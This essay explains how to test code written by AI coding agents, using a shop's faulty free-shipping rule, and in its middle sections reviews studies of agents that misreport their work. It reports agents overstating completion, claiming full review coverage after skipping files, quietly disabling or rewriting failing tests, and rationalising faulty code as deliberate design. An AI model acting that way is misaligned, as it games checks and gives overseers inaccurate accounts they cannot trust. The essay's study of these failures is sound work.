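Copying expected values from code is sometimes right. Programmers often have to change old code that has few tests and no reliable specification. Michael Feathers's *Characterization Testing* describes a way to record what such code does before changing it. The programmer writes a test with a dummy expected value, runs it, reads the actual value in the failure message, and pastes that value into the test. In an earlier paper, Feathers (2002) calls a set of tests with a similar purpose a "test covering".

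These steps are almost the same as the agent's, but the test has a different purpose. A characterization test documents what the code does, without claiming that the behaviour is correct. It is useful when a programmer wants to reorganise the code without changing its results. Users may also depend on old code's oddities. Feathers recalls fixing a bug early in his career and getting complaints from users who had relied on the behaviour he removed.

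A test that expects €48 would be useful if the shop had used the faulty shipping function for years and a programmer wanted to rewrite it without changing anybody's bill. Ideally, the test would have a name such as `test_current_bill_with_coupon`. But if the agent wrote the function this morning, it has no established behaviour to preserve, and the same test is not evidence that the function follows the shop's rule.

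A programmer can also check that a characterization test can fail. *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) recommends temporarily breaking the code, confirming that the expected assertion fails, and then undoing the change. This exposes assertions that can never fail, but it doesn't show that the expected value is right. A test that expects €48 from the faulty function will also fail if somebody breaks that function.

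### Tests that recompute the answer

Some tests copy the calculation instead of the result:

```python
def test_order_with_coupon():
    goods, coupon = 60, 20
    shipping = 0 if goods >= 50 else 5
    expected = goods * (100 - coupon) / 100 + shipping
    assert total(goods, coupon) == expected
```

This test repeats the faulty line from `total`, so it also arrives at €48 and passes. It would fail if the function were corrected. Calculating the expected value makes the test look more careful than hard-coding 48, but Roy Osherove warns that a test that reproduces the production logic also reproduces its bugs.

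A simpler version calls the function twice:

```python
expected = total(60, 20)
assert total(60, 20) == expected
```

This test is weak rather than fault-enforcing, because it passes with both the wrong and the right function. It can detect a crash or a result that varies between calls, but not a consistently wrong bill.

*Leaking domain knowledge to tests* acknowledges that a test with a copied calculation will at least fail if somebody later breaks the original. So will a characterization test. A second calculation can provide independent evidence only if somebody writes it from the rule without copying the code, as with Weyuker's pseudo-oracle.

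### Stand-ins that leave nothing real to check

Tests often replace part of a program with a stand-in, commonly called a mock. For example, a test of the shop's checkout should not charge a real credit card, so it may use a mock payment service that accepts every payment. Mocks can make tests faster and more predictable, but a test cannot find a fault in code that a mock has replaced.

Suppose the checkout page calls `total` and displays the bill. An agent might test it as follows:

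```python
def checkout_message(goods, coupon):
    return f"You pay €{total(goods, coupon):.2f}"

def test_checkout_with_coupon():
    with patch("shop.total", return_value=53):
        assert checkout_message(60, 20) == "You pay €53.00"
```

The `patch` line replaces `total` with a mock that always returns 53, so the faulty function never runs. The expected amount is correct and the test's name mentions a coupon, but the test checks only the wording and format of the message, not the shipping rule.

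*The curious case of tautological TDD* discusses a test that checks even less. The code under test gets a header from one component and passes it to another. The test replaces both components with mocks and checks that the code makes those calls, so its lines closely mirror the code's. If the real components need to be called differently, the test will still pass.

Agents do seem to add mocks more readily. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 across 2,168 software projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those attributed to agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. The rest may include commits from agents that left no trace in the project's records.

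The study identified mocks by looking for names such as "mock", "stub" and "fake", so it shows how often agents add mocks, but not how often a mock replaces the behaviour a test is supposed to check. To find that out, a reviewer has to see which real code still runs during the test.

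## Explanations that make wrong output look right

Suppose a programmer notices that the shipping function compares the €50 threshold with the price before the discount, and asks the agent why. The agent replies that this is deliberate, because a discount should never raise the bill. If the threshold applied after the discount, it says, a customer with €50 of goods and a 5% coupon would pay €47.50 plus €5 for shipping, or €52.50, compared with €50 without the coupon.

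The rule applies the threshold after discounts, so the correct bill is €52.50. The agent's arithmetic is right, and the shop's owner would probably want to hear about it, but a reason to change the specification does not justify code that breaks it. The agent could have asked the owner about this before writing the code, whereas explaining it afterwards makes a fault look like a design decision.

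The argument is also weaker than it sounds. Under both versions, €49 of goods without a coupon costs €54 and €50 of goods costs €50, so a customer can pay less by buying more. Any threshold of this kind produces such oddities. The agent's version removes one of them, but the agent didn't mention that this costs the shop €5 on every affected order.

### Why good reasons are easy to produce

Programmers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that there is nobody to ask about the reasoning behind AI-written code. An agent will answer such a question, but it writes the answer as it writes any other text, by continuing from the request, the code, the test results and the question. The answer has to fit that material, but it may not match what led the model to write the line. The agent could produce the same paragraph about fairness to customers with coupons whether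 it had overlooked the word "after" or copied a pattern common in other web shops.

A plausible reason is also easier to produce than correct code. The function must return the right bill for every price and coupon, while the reason only has to agree with the code and sound sensible. The agent could have defended the correct function just as well, by saying that the shop shouldn't pay to ship an order that brings in only €48.

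An agent's explanation is weak evidence that its code is right if the agent could explain wrong code almost as convincingly. Suppose 80% of the agent's functions are right, and it gives a convincing explanation for 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise a programmer's estimate that a function is right from 80% to only about 81%.

Some evidence suggests that the reasons models state can differ from the actual causes of their output, though little of it concerns code. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models' step-by-step reasoning left out what had driven their answers. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines customer-service agents that reported success on tasks they had failed. The worst of eight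 model families, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, reported success in 79% of its failures. In its written reasoning, it typically argued that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

An agent's reasoning can also differ from its final report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. None of this shows why an agent wrote a particular line, so a programmer should treat the agent's explanation as a guess, even when the agent presents it as a memory.

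### Misleading reports in real coding sessions

Agents also give misleading accounts without being challenged, in the reports they write when they finish. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed 339 claims from real sessions in which a user disputed the agent's report and the agent conceded. Of these claims, 69% overstated what the agent's work achieved and 12% were faulty technical explanations. The rest misdescribed what the agent had done or seen, or credited real work to the wrong place. The collection leaves out false claims that no user noticed.

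Some agents reported work they hadn't done. One listed a chart's button among "7 locations updated" with a new tooltip. It had written the tooltip and imported it into the chart's file, but had never attached it to the button. Another merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. In both cases, much of the work was real, which made the false part harder to notice.

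Agents also cited passing tests as proof of something the tests didn't check. One agent repaired a plugin that hung on startup and tested it with a mock in place of the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung again when the user tried it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, one agent reported that its only test passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests.

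When a test fails, the agent may say the test is wrong. In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, Zilberfeld (2026) found that an agent had declared tests wrong seven times during a single build. Zilberfeld normally checked only whether the tests passed, and learned of the test rewrites by having Claude search the build logs. An agent that changes the coupon test's expected value from €53 to €48 might report that the test "ignored free shipping on orders over €50". A programmer skimming the report would take this for routine maintenance.

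Estimates of how common misleading reports are depend on what researchers count. Yang and colleagues also checked 435 reports without waiting for a user to complain, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. The figures are compatible because even a minor error, such as a wrong file count, is enough to include a report in the 37%.

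Software can catch many of these claims by comparing them with the log of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues built a detector that found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. But suppose an agent misreads the shipping rule and reports that "free shipping depends on the price before the discount". The comparison would miss this error because the report accurately describes the shipping function.

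### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark, OverclaimBench, to measure false reports without judging intent or the quality of the work. Agents review a set of files, and the researchers compare each report with a record of the files the agent opened. The five scenarios are planning a software team's next stretch of work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service's security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. All the files in a scenario fit within each model's context window.

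Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. A file counted as covered if the agent's tools had displayed at least one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs.

The instructions asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have covered everything (52.8%) or failed to disclose the gap (27.5%). The combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

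The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each scenario:

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not disclose it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed full coverage | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap had an even higher miss rate, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. So an admission doesn't indicate a better review, but the user can learn from it that the remaining files still need to be checked.

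In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegating parts of the review to other agents. Delegation increased coverage but didn't make the reports more honest. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the delegated reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for appearing to complete tasks, but they did not test this. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and reduced them by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models in the benchmark, released later, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

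The benchmark's rates aren't good estimates for ordinary coding work. It has only five scenarios, and the researchers made the reviews demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Whether people are persuaded

A misleading explanation does the most harm when it changes a reviewer's decision. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this can happen without anyone intending it. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. The researchers trained small models this way and gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers.

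The models answered questions about long texts and argued for their answers. After the models were trained, people accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 41%. With a different reward, the share rose from 47% to 70%. The answers were hardly more accurate, but the arguments had become more consistent and the invented evidence more believable.

The share of wrong programs that people accepted also rose, from 30% to 48%, but the evaluators saw only the program and no argument for it. The trained model's code was harder to read and passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write. The study's evidence about persuasive prose therefore comes from the questions about texts. The models were also tiny by current standards.

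In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers a function and a model-written assertion about its output, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

Some of the assertions came with a comment explaining them. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' judgement. Their judgement was worse with comments that left out a condition than with accurate ones, but those incomplete comments raised their confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. The comments only described the assertions. An argument that answers a specific objection, like the one about the coupon, might be more persuasive, but the experiment didn't test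 that.

Explanations can also increase trust without improving decisions. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants trusted an AI reviewer more when it gave fuller explanations. The experiment did not test whether the explanations helped them reject bad advice. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier research in which even incorrect explanations increased people's reliance on AI recommendations.

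Reviewers may well notice cruder mismatches. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.7% of 23,247 agent-written pull requests had descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. Projects accepted 28% of these, compared with 80% of the rest. But the mismatch may not be the reason for this gap. More than half of the mismatched requests came from GitHub Copilot, and projects accepted almost none of those. For three of the other four agents, the difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant.

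### Whether model reviewers are persuaded

Many teams also use language models to review agents' work. Advani asked five models to tell customer-service tasks that an agent had completed from those it had only claimed to complete. The best score was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three of the models that Advani examined more closely gave much higher completion ratings to conversations with confident closing language, whether or not the agent had succeeded. But deleting the closing message raised the best score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the confident ending was not the main problem.

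Newer experiments on code are more encouraging. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), researchers added the agent's own report to a random selection of the patches that model judges evaluated. They predicted that this would make the judges accept more failed patches, but found no such increase. Excluding empty patches and invalid verdicts, the largest rise for any judge was 0.4 percentage points.

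In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six recent models review short Python and Java programs, and they accepted only about 1% of the buggy ones. Farrag also cites a study in which telling two model judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts.

These results suggest that a favourable summary sways recent models less than it swayed the older models in Advani's study, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. They don't show what happens when a coding agent answers the reviewer's objection with a good argument. Farrag's reviewers also had written requirements to compare the programs with. When a requirement is ambiguous, a model reviewer may misread it the same way the coding agent did.

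### When the agent is right

An agent may be right when it says a test is wrong. One test that Zilberfeld's agent called wrong was meant to recreate a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, but it never ran those operations at the same time. Leaving it unchanged would have preserved a useless check. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro also found many tests that rejected correct code.

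Farrag found similar problems in the benchmarks used to evaluate code reviewers. In one, the released checking code defined its assertions but never ran them. When a model rejected a program labelled correct, Farrag therefore looked for an input on which the program failed. This search exposed defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit of the labels.

After these corrections, the models still rejected 5.9% of the correct programs when asked to explain the problem and propose a fix, compared with 3.7% when asked only for a verdict. Some of their proposed fixes broke working programs. A programmer can't safely accept or dismiss every objection, so they need a way to check each one.

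### Turning an explanation into a prediction

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that explanations help people only to the extent that they make checking possible. One of Farrag's reviewers, Claude Haiku, gave a checkable explanation when it rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It explained that a call with 35 and 21 leads to a call with 14 and 21, which then repeats forever. Anyone can check this by following the steps or running the function, and can work out the right answer, 7, without trusting the model.

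The agent's defence of the shipping function can be checked in much the same way:

1. Find an input for which the two readings of the rule give different results. An order of €100 with a 20% coupon is no use, because it costs €80 under both. An order of €50 with a 5% coupon costs €47.50 if the threshold applies before the discount and €52.50 if it applies afterwards.
2. Work out the expected result from the specification, without using the code or the agent's explanation. The discounted price of €47.50 is below the threshold, so the bill should be €52.50.
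3. If the specification doesn't settle the question, or the result seems undesirable, ask the owner what this customer should pay.
4. Run the code on that input and compare.

The function returns €47.50, so it breaks the current rule. If the owner confirms the rule, the agent has to correct the code. If the owner is convinced by the agent's point, the specification should change first, and the existing code will then be right. Either way, the programmer can use the agreed amount as the expected value in a test.

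Only some questions need the owner. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey describes how a team at Salesforce separates "lookup", which an agent can resolve from existing evidence, from "judgment", which requires a person's decision. For one feature, agents found almost every answer in the code and its history. The one question left for a person was whether removing a link to a data field should clear the whole value or keep any fixed text in it. The team chose to clear it, which contradicted the draft specification, so it changed the specification and tests before changing any code. Similarly, an agent can look up whether the shipping rule applies after discounts, but a person has to decide whether it should.

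Explanations of technical problems can be tested too. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent explained a missing message by claiming that a tool called Fractor never prints "Fractor is done!" in a trial run. The user refuted this by producing a trial run that contained the message, although the original problem remained unsolved.

A successful fix does not necessarily confirm the agent's explanation. Another agent blamed silent audio on one component. Bypassing the whole audio processing chain later restored the sound, but the fault could have been anywhere in that chain. Testing the explanation would have required changing only the suspected component.

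Programmers use specific inputs to check code, but often only after they suspect a mistake. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, the programmers worked through an input that would make it fail. In 14 of those 18, they were confirming a doubt they already had.

This check can therefore miss an assertion that raises no doubt. In the main experiment, one incorrect assertion tested a function that returns the values two lists share, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the expected value in the assertion was [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong.

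## Writing a failing test that states the intended behaviour

When a programmer suspects that an agent's code is wrong, a single well-chosen order can settle the question, and a test can preserve that order for later. The test should fail on the current code because the code breaks the specification, and pass once somebody has corrected the code. Writing one takes six steps:

1. Name the wrong behaviour in one sentence.
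2. Find the clause of the specification that it breaks, or ask the specification's owner if there is none.
3. Choose the smallest input on which the two readings differ.
4. Work out the expected result from the specification, without running the code.
5. Test at the level a user sees.
6. Run the test and confirm that it fails for the reason in step 1.

### From a complaint to a clause

For the shop, the sentence might be "An order that a coupon takes below €50 still ships free", which a customer or the owner could observe. "The coupon code is broken" is too vague to test, and "`total` compares the wrong variable" is a diagnosis, which may be wrong even when the complaint is justified.

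The shop's rule covers this case. Goods worth €50 or more after discounts ship free, and the current behaviour ignores the words "after discounts".

Sometimes no clause in the specification covers the case. An order of €53.76 with a 7% coupon comes to €49.9968, which the shop would display as €50.00. If the shop rounds the price before comparing it with the free-shipping threshold, the order ships free. If it compares first, the customer pays €55.00, including shipping. The rule doesn't mention rounding, so the owner should choose between them, because a programmer who picks one and writes a test for it is deciding what the shop charges.

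An agent can help find such gaps. *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, uses the example of a rate limiter, which gives each client a balance of tokens that refills over time and refuses any request that needs more tokens than the client has. The description left out requests that need more tokens than the balance can ever hold. One agent might reasonably raise an error for such a request, and another might treat it as an ordinary refusal. The slides recommend asking the agent to list the normal, boundary and invalid cases, with the possible outcomes of each, and leaving the choice to a person.

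### Choosing the input

With a 20% coupon, the two readings of the shipping rule differ only for goods priced from €50 to just under €62.50.

"Smallest" here means the simplest order that shows the difference, with one amount, one coupon, and no loyalty scheme or second discount. Every extra feature is another possible reason for the test to fail. Goods of €60 with a 20% coupon are enough, and the amounts are easy to check in your head.

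The order with the smallest numbers would be €50 with a 1% coupon, but it lies right on the threshold, where a second mistake could hide the first. Suppose the function used the price before the discount and required more than €50 instead of €50 or more. It would charge shipping on this order and return the correct bill by accident, but it would still return the wrong bill for the €60 order.

An input can also match the clause without exposing the fault. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) describes a function that splits a list into chunks and must reject any chunk size below 1. A model turned this rule into a test with a size of 0, which the code already rejected. The code failed only with a size of −1.

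### Working out the expected result

A 20% discount on €60 is €12, which leaves €48. That is less than €50, so shipping costs €5 and the bill is €53. The programmer can work this out from the rule without looking at the function.

In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, Mughal and Bilal (2026) suggest asking what one would cite to defend any given verdict. A programmer can defend €53 by citing the shop's rule, but the only support for €48 is the function itself.

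Knowing the rule matters more than thinking hard about unusual cases. Haeri and Ghelichi took eight small Python tasks and had models write code from short requests that left out some of the rules. Of the 48 drafts, 30 were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the drafts:

| What the model received | Wrong drafts its tests caught (of 30) |
|---|---|
| The request, with advice to plan the tests by breaking the task into behaviours | 2 |
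| The request, with advice to cover invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The request and the full rules, as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request and the full rules, as a list with one test for each | 30 |

The comparison was bound to favour the full rules, since the drafts often got wrong what the requests had left out. But it shows that general advice to be thorough is a poor substitute for the missing information.

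A small experiment in *LM2Alloy* (2026) compares requirements with code as the source of the expected behaviour. A model wrote two formal descriptions of a program that stores feature flags, which are named switches that turn parts of a program on and off. The description based on the project's documentation included a condition to check that names were unique, while the one based on the source code assumed they were unique. The program accepted duplicate names, and only the tests based on the documentation exposed this.

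### The finished test

In this small example, `total` calculates the bill that the customer sees, so the test can call `total` directly. If the checkout page changed the bill further, the test should go through the page. In the rate-limiter example, the test makes a request too large for the client's limit ever to allow. It checks that the limiter returns "never retry" and that the scheduler, which acts on that response, adds nothing to its queue.

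Here is the test for the shop:

```python
def test_coupon_can_take_order_below_free_shipping():
    # Rule: €50 or more AFTER discounts ships free; otherwise €5.
    # €60 less 20% is €48, so the customer pays €48 + €5.
    assert total(60, 20) == 53
```

The widely used test runner pytest reports:

```
>       assert total(60, 20) == 53
E       assert 48.0 == 53
E        +  where 48.0 = total(60, 20)
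```

The test expects €53 and gets €48. Its name describes the behaviour, and the comment shows where the expected amount comes from, so a programmer who sees it fail next year can tell whether the code or the test needs to change. Freeman and Pryce (2009) write in *Growing Object-Oriented Software, Guided by Tests* that "the point of a test is not to pass but to fail". They add that programmers should avoid failures they cannot diagnose.

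The test needs a companion at the boundary. Goods of €62.50 with a 20% coupon cost exactly €50, which counts as "€50 or more", so the order ships free:

```python
def test_exactly_50_after_coupon_ships_free():
    assert total(62.50, 20) == 50
```

This test already passes, because the faulty function also returns €50. Its purpose is to catch bad corrections:

| Version of `total` | €60 with 20% off, expects €53 | €62.50 with 20% off, expects €50 |
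|---|---|---|
| Current: threshold before the discount | €48, fails | €50, passes |
| Shipping on every order with a coupon | €53, passes | €55, fails |
| Free shipping only above €50 after the discount | €53, passes | €55, fails |
| Correct | €53, passes | €50, passes |

A test that has only ever passed might be unable to fail. In *Red/green TDD*, a guide for people who work with coding agents, Willison warns that a new test nobody has seen fail may already pass without the new code, and so not exercise it. The programmer can see the boundary test fail by running it on one of the bad corrections in the table.

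### Failing for the right reason

When a test fails, the cause may be in the code, the test or the data the test uses. Running the test only on the faulty code won't show whether it reveals the fault or is invalid, because either kind of test would fail.

Suppose the shop's test goes through the checkout page and uses a coupon from a fixture, which is data prepared for tests. Several things could turn it red:

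| Cause | What the run reports | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| The test file does not import the checkout function | `NameError` | No comparison took place |
| The coupon in the fixture has expired | €60, expected €53 | The actual bill is not the €48 the programmer predicted |
| The programmer forgot to subtract the discount | €48, expected €65 | Only a second calculation of the expected bill |
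| The fault in the shipping rule | €48, expected €53 | Both numbers are as predicted |

You can recognise the missing import just by reading the failure message. blog.ploeh.dk's *A red-green-refactor checklist* (2019) lists four questions for checking a failure: did you run the test, did it fail, did an assertion cause the failure, and was it the last assertion? In the post's example, the first run fails because the function has no implementation and raises an exception. The author then makes the function return an empty string, and the test fails at the assertion because it expected "1".

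The question about the last assertion matters when a test checks several things in turn, because an early check can stop the test before it reaches the comparison that states the intended behaviour. Early checks can still be useful, and *The Four Stages of Testing That Help Your Focus* (2022) recommends "confidence checks", assertions about the test's own set-up. A check that the coupon is valid and worth 20% would have identified the expired coupon immediately.

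Without such a check, the expired coupon is easy to miss because the test still fails at its last assertion. It helps to predict the result before running the test. Needham (2010), in *TDD*, describes asking a programming partner how a test will fail and why it will fail that way. If the prediction is €48 and the result is €60, the checkout never applied the coupon.

Predicting the actual result won't reveal a wrong expected value. The programmer who forgot the discount sees the predicted €48 and may be satisfied. Somebody has to confirm the €53 independently, ideally the owner or a colleague who has read the rule but not the test. An old invoice for a similar order would also work if the shop calculated it correctly.

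If a known-good version of the code exists, running the test on it is the best check for all three mistakes. That version may be a release from before the fault appeared or a quick correction that the programmer intends to throw away. A test that also fails on that version is probably invalid. A pass is less conclusive, because a programmer who wrote both the correction and the test may have misread the rule the same way in each.

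Even a properly failing test shows only that the code breaks the rule on one input. It doesn't show where the fault is, how many other orders are affected, or whether the owner would still choose this rule.

*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, says that a failing test proves something only if someone checks why it fails. It describes an agent that wrote its tests first, but some of those tests got their expected answers by running the code they were supposed to check. In one arrangement the article describes, the agent writes the failing test and a person reviews it before the agent writes any code.

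### The red step in test-driven development

The habit of watching a test fail first comes from test-driven development (TDD), which the programmer Kent Beck popularised. Beck says he rediscovered the method between 1994, when he wrote the testing tool SUnit, and October 1995, when he demonstrated the method to a colleague at a conference. He published a book on TDD in 2002 and restated the method in an article in December 2023.

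In the article, Beck, in *Canon TDD*, gives five steps:

1. List the scenarios the new behaviour should cover.
2. Turn exactly one of them into a test that runs.
3. Change the code until this test and all earlier ones pass.
4. Tidy the code, if it needs it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

Beck suggests writing the test backwards from its assertion. For the shop, that means starting with "the customer pays €53" and then asking which order should produce that bill. He also warns against pasting values the code has computed into the expected results, because this "defeats double checking".

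Beck's red step differs from a failing test for an agent's finished code because in TDD the behaviour usually doesn't exist yet. In *Test-Driven Development By Example*, Beck explains that the first test may not even compile. The shop's function already exists and returns a number, so an error about a missing function would point to a mistake in the test.

### Properties that hold for every order

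Working out €53 by hand is easy, but nobody can do it for thousands of orders, and for some programs nobody knows the exact answer to even one. A test can instead check a property, a statement that must be true of every valid input and its output. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write this as:

**for every input x, if pre(x) then P(x, f(x))**

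Here f is the program, pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P is the property. A property-based testing tool, such as Hypothesis for Python, draws many inputs at random and checks the property on each. When an input fails, the tool "shrinks" it by trying simpler inputs until it has a small example that still fails.

One property of the shop's rule is that every bill is at least €5, because an order either is charged €5 for shipping or has a discounted price of at least €50. The faulty function breaks this property because it can give free shipping to an order that a large coupon has made almost free. If prices are whole euros and coupons are whole percentages, the simplest failure is €50 of goods with a 91% coupon, which the function bills at €4.50.

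This finds the fault without needing an expected total for any order, but only when a coupon is above 90%. If the shop never issues coupons that large, they are not valid inputs, and the faulty function satisfies the property for every valid order.

Properties often catch fewer bugs than they seem to. Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, considers a function that reverses a list. Reversing a list twice should restore the original, and a tool can check this on any number of random lists. But a function that returns every list unchanged also passes. A single test that expects [1, 2, 3] to become [3, 2, 1] would catch this bug.

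Hughes suggests constructing an input whose answer is easy to predict, to make a property stronger without recalculating the answer inside the test. For example, a test of a search function can insert an item and then search for it.

As with single examples, it matters whether a property comes from the specification or the code. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, ran two agents on 25 applications that other agents had built. One wrote down properties from the requirements before it opened the code, and the other worked from the code alone. Together they found 169 likely bugs:

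| Found by | Likely bugs |
|---|---|
| Both agents | 70 |
| Only the agent that started from the requirements | 56 |
| Only the agent that worked from the code | 43 |

The bugs that only the requirements-based agent found were mostly errors in calculations or in how the application tracked its state. Those that only the code-based agent found more often involved malformed input.

The figures are approximate because a language model decided which failures were bugs, and the researchers checked only 25 by hand. The two agents also had different instructions, so access to the requirements may not explain the whole difference.

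### Relations between two runs

Under the shop's rule, the bill depends only on the price after discounts. Goods of €60 with a 20% coupon and goods of €48 without one must therefore cost the same:

```python
assert total(60, 20) == total(48)
```

The faulty function returns €48 for the first order and €53 for the second. The test fails, although it contains no expected total.

This is metamorphic testing, which *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) credits to T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, who proposed it in 1998. The tester starts with one input, changes it in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the program on both inputs, and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. One relation can check any number of inputs, so Hypothesis can generate the orders:

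```python
@given(st.integers(0, 200), st.integers(0, 100))
def test_only_the_discounted_price_matters(goods, coupon):
    discounted = goods * (100 - coupon) / 100
    assert total(goods, coupon) == approx(total(discounted))
```

The first line generates whole-euro prices up to €200 and coupons up to 100%. `approx` ignores tiny rounding errors that could otherwise make the test fail on correct code. About a third of the combinations expose the fault, so the tool will find one almost immediately. It should then shrink the failure to €50 of goods with a 1% coupon, for which the function charges €49.50, although it charges €54.50 for €49.50 of goods without a coupon.

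Relations are especially useful for programs with no single right answer. Naziri and colleagues describe tests of the engines that run language models. Nobody can specify the exact text of a response, but a test can check that the text stays the same whatever other requests the engine is handling.

A relation can show that two results are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. It also misses errors that affect both. A function that charged €7 for shipping would satisfy the relation above, and so would one that returned zero for every order. The test that expects €53 catches both errors, so the shop should keep it too.

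### When an appealing property is false

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes metamorphic relations as necessary properties of the intended functionality, but some relations that seem necessary are not.

For example, a coupon can raise the total under the shop's rule, even though it seems obvious that it never should. In the earlier case, a 2% coupon raised the total for €50 of goods to €54. This happens whenever the discount takes the price below €50 but is worth less than the €5 shipping charge, which is possible only for goods priced at €50 or more but less than €55.

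A test of this property would pass on the faulty function and fail on the correct one, so an agent trying to make it pass would have a reason to keep the fault.

A programmer could weaken the property until the correct function satisfies it, for instance by requiring only that a coupon never raises the total by €5 or more. But the faulty function satisfies that too, so the test no longer catches the fault. *PropGen* (2026), which generates properties for mobile apps, had a similar problem on a small scale. False alarms came from 127 of its properties, and an automatic step repaired all but nine, mostly by changing when the property applied or what it required. In four of the nine, the revision departed from what the test was meant to check.

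Agents also propose properties that sound right but misstate what the developers wanted. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent test 100 Python packages. The agent proposed that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. The function sometimes returned other days for the older Julian calendar, which the maintainers said was intended because the calendar systems differ. The agent also assumed that the `LookupDict` class should behave like Python's ordinary dictionary, although a maintainer had already explained that it was not supposed to.

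Maaz and colleagues judged 56% of a sample of the agent's bug reports to be valid. Naziri and colleagues used the same agent with a newer model on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and judged only 9 of 30 sampled test failures to be real faults. The samples aren't comparable, since Maaz and colleagues had first discarded the lowest-rated reports. In both studies, though, many failures came from a property the program was never supposed to satisfy or from some other mistake in the test. The method can still be worthwhile, because maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs from the tests in the later study.

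### Comparison with a reference program

A differential test compares the program's output with that of a reference program, such as Weyuker's pseudo-oracle. If the shop's accountant has a spreadsheet that calculates bills from the rule, a programmer can run thousands of orders through both the program and the spreadsheet. The reference can be slow and simple, as long as it is right.

Sometimes the reference is another part of the same program. In one of Naziri and colleagues' examples, an agent tested a PostgreSQL function that returns the value in a particular row of a range. The test listed the whole range with a different function, then picked the row from that list. The two results differed when tied rows were excluded in one unusual way. In that study, 41% of the tests the agent wrote compared the output with another run or another implementation.

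A reference is useful only if it is unlikely to contain the same mistake as the code it checks. Mughal and Bilal consider an independently developed program the strongest kind of reference and agreement among several programs from the same model the weakest.

Six agents, running four different models, each wrote a rate limiter from the same vague description. The intended behaviour was to reject requests for zero tokens or a negative number of tokens. All six programs accepted a request for zero tokens, and five accepted a negative request, which in four of those five raised the client's balance above its limit. Comparing the programs would not have exposed the zero-token error, because all six made it. Similarly, six agents that all applied the €50 threshold before the discount would produce the same wrong bills.

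### Tests that demand too much

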